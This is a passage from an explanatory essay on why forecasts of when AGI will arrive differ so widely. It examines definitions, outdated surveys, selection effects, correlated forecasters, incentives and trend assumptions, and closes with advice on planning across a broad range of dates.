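- **Skill.** AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, while Alexander only asks that it could do 90% of the jobs. He expects AI to take about four more years to surpass the top geniuses in 90% of fields, so four years seems a reasonable allowance.
- **Cost.** On METR's tasks, AI already costs far less than LEAP's limit of five times human labour, so the limit may never matter. But if the first AGI cost 50 times as much as a person and its price fell by two-thirds a year, it would take about two years to meet the limit.
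- **Agreement.** More than half of the panel has to be convinced. People already disagree about whether present systems are AGI, so this might take one to three years.

The cost limit and the need for agreement therefore account for perhaps 1 to 5 years, and all three differences together for 5 to 9, which leaves 8 to 12 of the 17 years unexplained. The differences could explain the rest only if the panel took about a decade to agree that a system qualified after it went on sale. Alexander's median for AI actually doing half of all knowledge-work jobs is only ten years after AGI.

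The forecasts for TED-AI also suggest that definitions are not the main cause of the disagreement. TED-AI must match the top experts, which is harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional. Yet Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt all dated it between 2029 and 2034 in the month LEAP's experts began answering. Sarma and colleagues likewise conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement. They note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

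### The age of the data

The 2023 survey can look newer than it is because a journal published the paper in October 2025, two years after researchers answered the survey in autumn 2023. Sarma and colleagues still called it the most recent large survey in early 2026. By then AI Impacts had run its next survey but had not published the results.

Old survey answers can be badly out of date. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers in 2022 expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027. In 2023 they expected it by 2025, although AI could arguably do it already. The median researcher in 2023 gave only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. Lifland and colleagues now think an AI even more capable than that will probably arrive in 2027.

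However, the gap already existed when the survey was new. Ord recalls in *Broad Timelines* that a few years ago Kokotajlo's median for AI able to replace 99% of remote jobs was 2027. The surveyed researchers' date for HLMI was 20 years later. Since 2023 Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and Erdil's earlier, so individual forecasters have not all moved away from the survey's date. LEAP's answers are more recent, from 2026.

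Individual opinions can go out of date within weeks. Wiblin says the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and expected them to need another decade. Two months later, Karpathy tried newer agents and compared them to a "powerful alien tool". Wiblin was meanwhile finishing a video on why AGI forecasts had moved later, and he now says it may be the worst-timed thing he has ever published.

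The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in April, August and November 2026, but LEAP's experts answered before the August revision. Comparing the experts' date of 2050 with the project's November forecast may therefore overstate the current disagreement.

### Who publishes a date

People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it and write about it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers expect AGI within ten years and the other 800 expect it later. If 10% of the first group publish a date but only 1% of the second group do, there will be 20 early dates and 8 late ones in print. About 71% of the published dates would then be early, although only 20% of the researchers expect AGI that soon.

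Opinion seems to vary with where people work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies, though 25 interviews are too few to measure the size of the difference. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they didn't agree on when it would happen.

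The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked two groups of forecasters how likely it was that, within the next few years, AI would make as much progress in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. So some of the disagreement is probably about how capable AI will become, rather than what effect capable AI would have on research.

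Some people with early dates may have studied the evidence, decided that AGI was near, and only then begun to work on it, so selection doesn't show that early dates are wrong.

Experienced forecasters also give late dates, not only survey respondents who rarely think about AGI. LEAP's experts make forecasts about AI every month and still chose 2050. Superforecasters, whom the institute selected for accuracy rather than interest in AI, gave 2047, though Todd's scores are a reason to give their date less weight.

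### Forecasters who rely on one another

Agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence if they got their dates from each other. Alexander mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, and he wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, Lifland and others. Kokotajlo gives some weight to Lifland's and Greenblatt's views, and Greenblatt introduced the definition of TED-AI that the group uses. Patel published a probability curve that Todd had drawn as an illustration, and said it roughly represented his own uncertainty.

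A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If n forecasts are equally reliable and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasts:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The correlation is 0 if the forecasters' errors are unrelated and 1 if they all make the same error. For five forecasters with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent forecasters is 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.7. The table compares these five forecasters with the 1,714 answers used to calculate the HLMI date from the 2023 survey.

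| Correlation between errors | Five forecasters count as | 1,714 survey answers count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1,714 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 |

Nobody knows the real correlations. They are presumably lower among survey respondents, most of whom have never discussed HLMI with each other, than among five forecasters who talk regularly. But respondents read the same news and remember the same past rate of progress, and even a small correlation removes most of the benefit of a large sample. The survey probably contains more independent information than the five forecasts, but far less than 340 times as much.

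In November, many forecasters also changed their dates because of the same evidence, METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues call it the biggest single reason for their change, and Mowshowitz discusses several other people who reconsidered their forecasts after reading it. If METR overestimated how much AI is speeding up research, all of these forecasts are probably too early.

Sarma and colleagues find it significant that surveys, prediction markets and forecasting models have all moved towards earlier dates, because they consider these methods independent. The methods seem less independent than that, since the people who use them watch the same AI models and read each other's work. The review also cites as support an "independent" European assessment of the same evidence, which RAND itself published. Kokotajlo and Cotra gave feedback on the review, and language models wrote most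 of its text, partly from what they had learned in training.

Relying on other people's views can make a forecast later as well as earlier. Alexander sides with Lifland, whose dates are later than Kokotajlo's. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* reports that deferring to others makes their own median somewhat later and their range wider, but also raises their probability of AGI arriving very soon. Readers could count independent opinions more easily if forecasters published their dates from both before and after considering other people's views.

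### Incentives and inside information

Predicting an early date for AGI can help an AI company raise money. Large technology companies are investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, but Sarma and colleagues note that the companies spending the most often make the boldest predictions too, so the spending isn't independent evidence for them. A company might also invest because it fears falling behind its competitors. Even a 10% chance of AGI by 2031 could justify a huge investment if falling behind would ruin the company.

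AI company staff don't always act as if they want to impress investors. Wiblin lists a statement, signed by more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies, calling for an international effort to develop ways to manage the speed of AI development. Most of the people whose forecasts fall near 2031 don't work for an AI company, so a wish to attract investment can't explain their forecasts.

Some forecasters also have information that the public doesn't. *AI 2027* drew on experience at OpenAI, and company staff use new models before anyone else. Seeing a model six months early doesn't justify moving a forecast by 16 years, but learning that progress has doubled in speed could justify moving it by several. METR needed Anthropic's internal data to assess whether progress had doubled in speed. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so outsiders can't judge how much it should change a forecast.

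Forecasts can also affect when AGI arrives. Investors who believe it is close may pay for the chips that bring it closer, while governments that believe the same may slow development down. Lifland and colleagues used their November forecast to argue for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If they succeed, a Superhuman AI Researcher may not arrive in 2027, and nobody will be able to tell whether it would have arrived then without the pause.

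### Disagreement about the trend

Sarma and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to three questions:

1. Will larger versions of present systems be enough for AGI, or does it need a new approach?
2. How quickly would AGI change the economy?
3. How quickly would AI improve after reaching human level?

The first question matters most for the date of AGI. LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon suggest that it also explains part of the gap between the panel and Alexander. The 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began in April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, doubling about every seven months, but gave only a 50% chance that it would reach 8 hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes 1.2 doublings, so each doubling would take roughly two and a half to three years.

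The two medians may come from different people, and a skewed forecast can suggest slower progress than the forecaster thinks most likely. Still, many of the experts seem to have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland, by contrast, assumed that the time horizon would double every 4 to 4.5 months. By November, the 80% horizon had probably already reached about 8 hours.

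The experts may therefore choose an earlier date for AGI when the institute next asks them. They could also keep their current date, since someone can accept METR's trend and still doubt, as Erdil does, that we can learn much about AGI from it. According to Sarma and colleagues, the best evidence would come from models whose training costs $10 billion or more. Present methods may be enough if those models handle unfamiliar kinds of problems well, but AGI probably needs new methods if they improve only on tasks like the ones they trained on.

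Doubts about present methods don't always lead to a late date. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack an adequate model of the world. Yet in October 2024 he expected human-level AI to take "several years if not a decade", which is close to Alexander's 2034, though he added that it could take much longer.

### Planning with a wide range of dates

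Ord thinks people should stop trying to decide whether the early or the late forecasters are right. Well-informed people disagree so much that anyone who gives a narrow forecast has to be nearly certain that most of them are wrong. Many of them are also very uncertain. Ord's 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. In an August interview with Wiblin, Ord kept the median at 2038 but couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

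One way to follow this advice is to average several people's probabilities. Alexander's figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2031. LEAP's imply about 8%, if its 20% chance by 2039 is spread evenly over the years. If we give them equal weight and ignore their different definitions, the chance by the end of 2031 is

(40% + 8%) ÷ 2 = 24%

and it reaches 50% in about 2044. The result depends on the weights, and nothing in Ord's argument determines what they should be. Someone who trusts METR's November findings would reasonably give LEAP's spring forecast less weight.

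Planners shouldn't choose whichever date they like just because the range is wide. Ord compares doing so to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Planning only for the most likely period is also a mistake. In the version of Kokotajlo's forecast that Ord uses, TED-AI has a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. A plan that works only in the next term therefore has a 65% chance of being wrong about the timing.

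Ord wants governments to prepare more for early AI, but suspects that people who already work on AI safety may neglect projects that take five years or more. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much influence. Ord sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. It would lose much more under the AI Futures Project's November forecast. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Broad Timelines* agrees that forecasts should cover a wide range but still thinks most people should focus on early dates.

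Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for several scenarios, as defence planners do, without waiting for agreement on how likely each one is. Safety measures should respond to what AI can do, even before many people use it, while policies on jobs can wait for measurable effects on employment. Planners should also decide in advance what would make them reconsider a late forecast, such as AI doing more than half of AI research.

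They also ask for forecasts that compare possible decisions. A government can't decide whether to act just from knowing that there is a 20% chance of AGI by some year. It would be more useful to know how limiting large training runs or paying for more safety research would change that chance.
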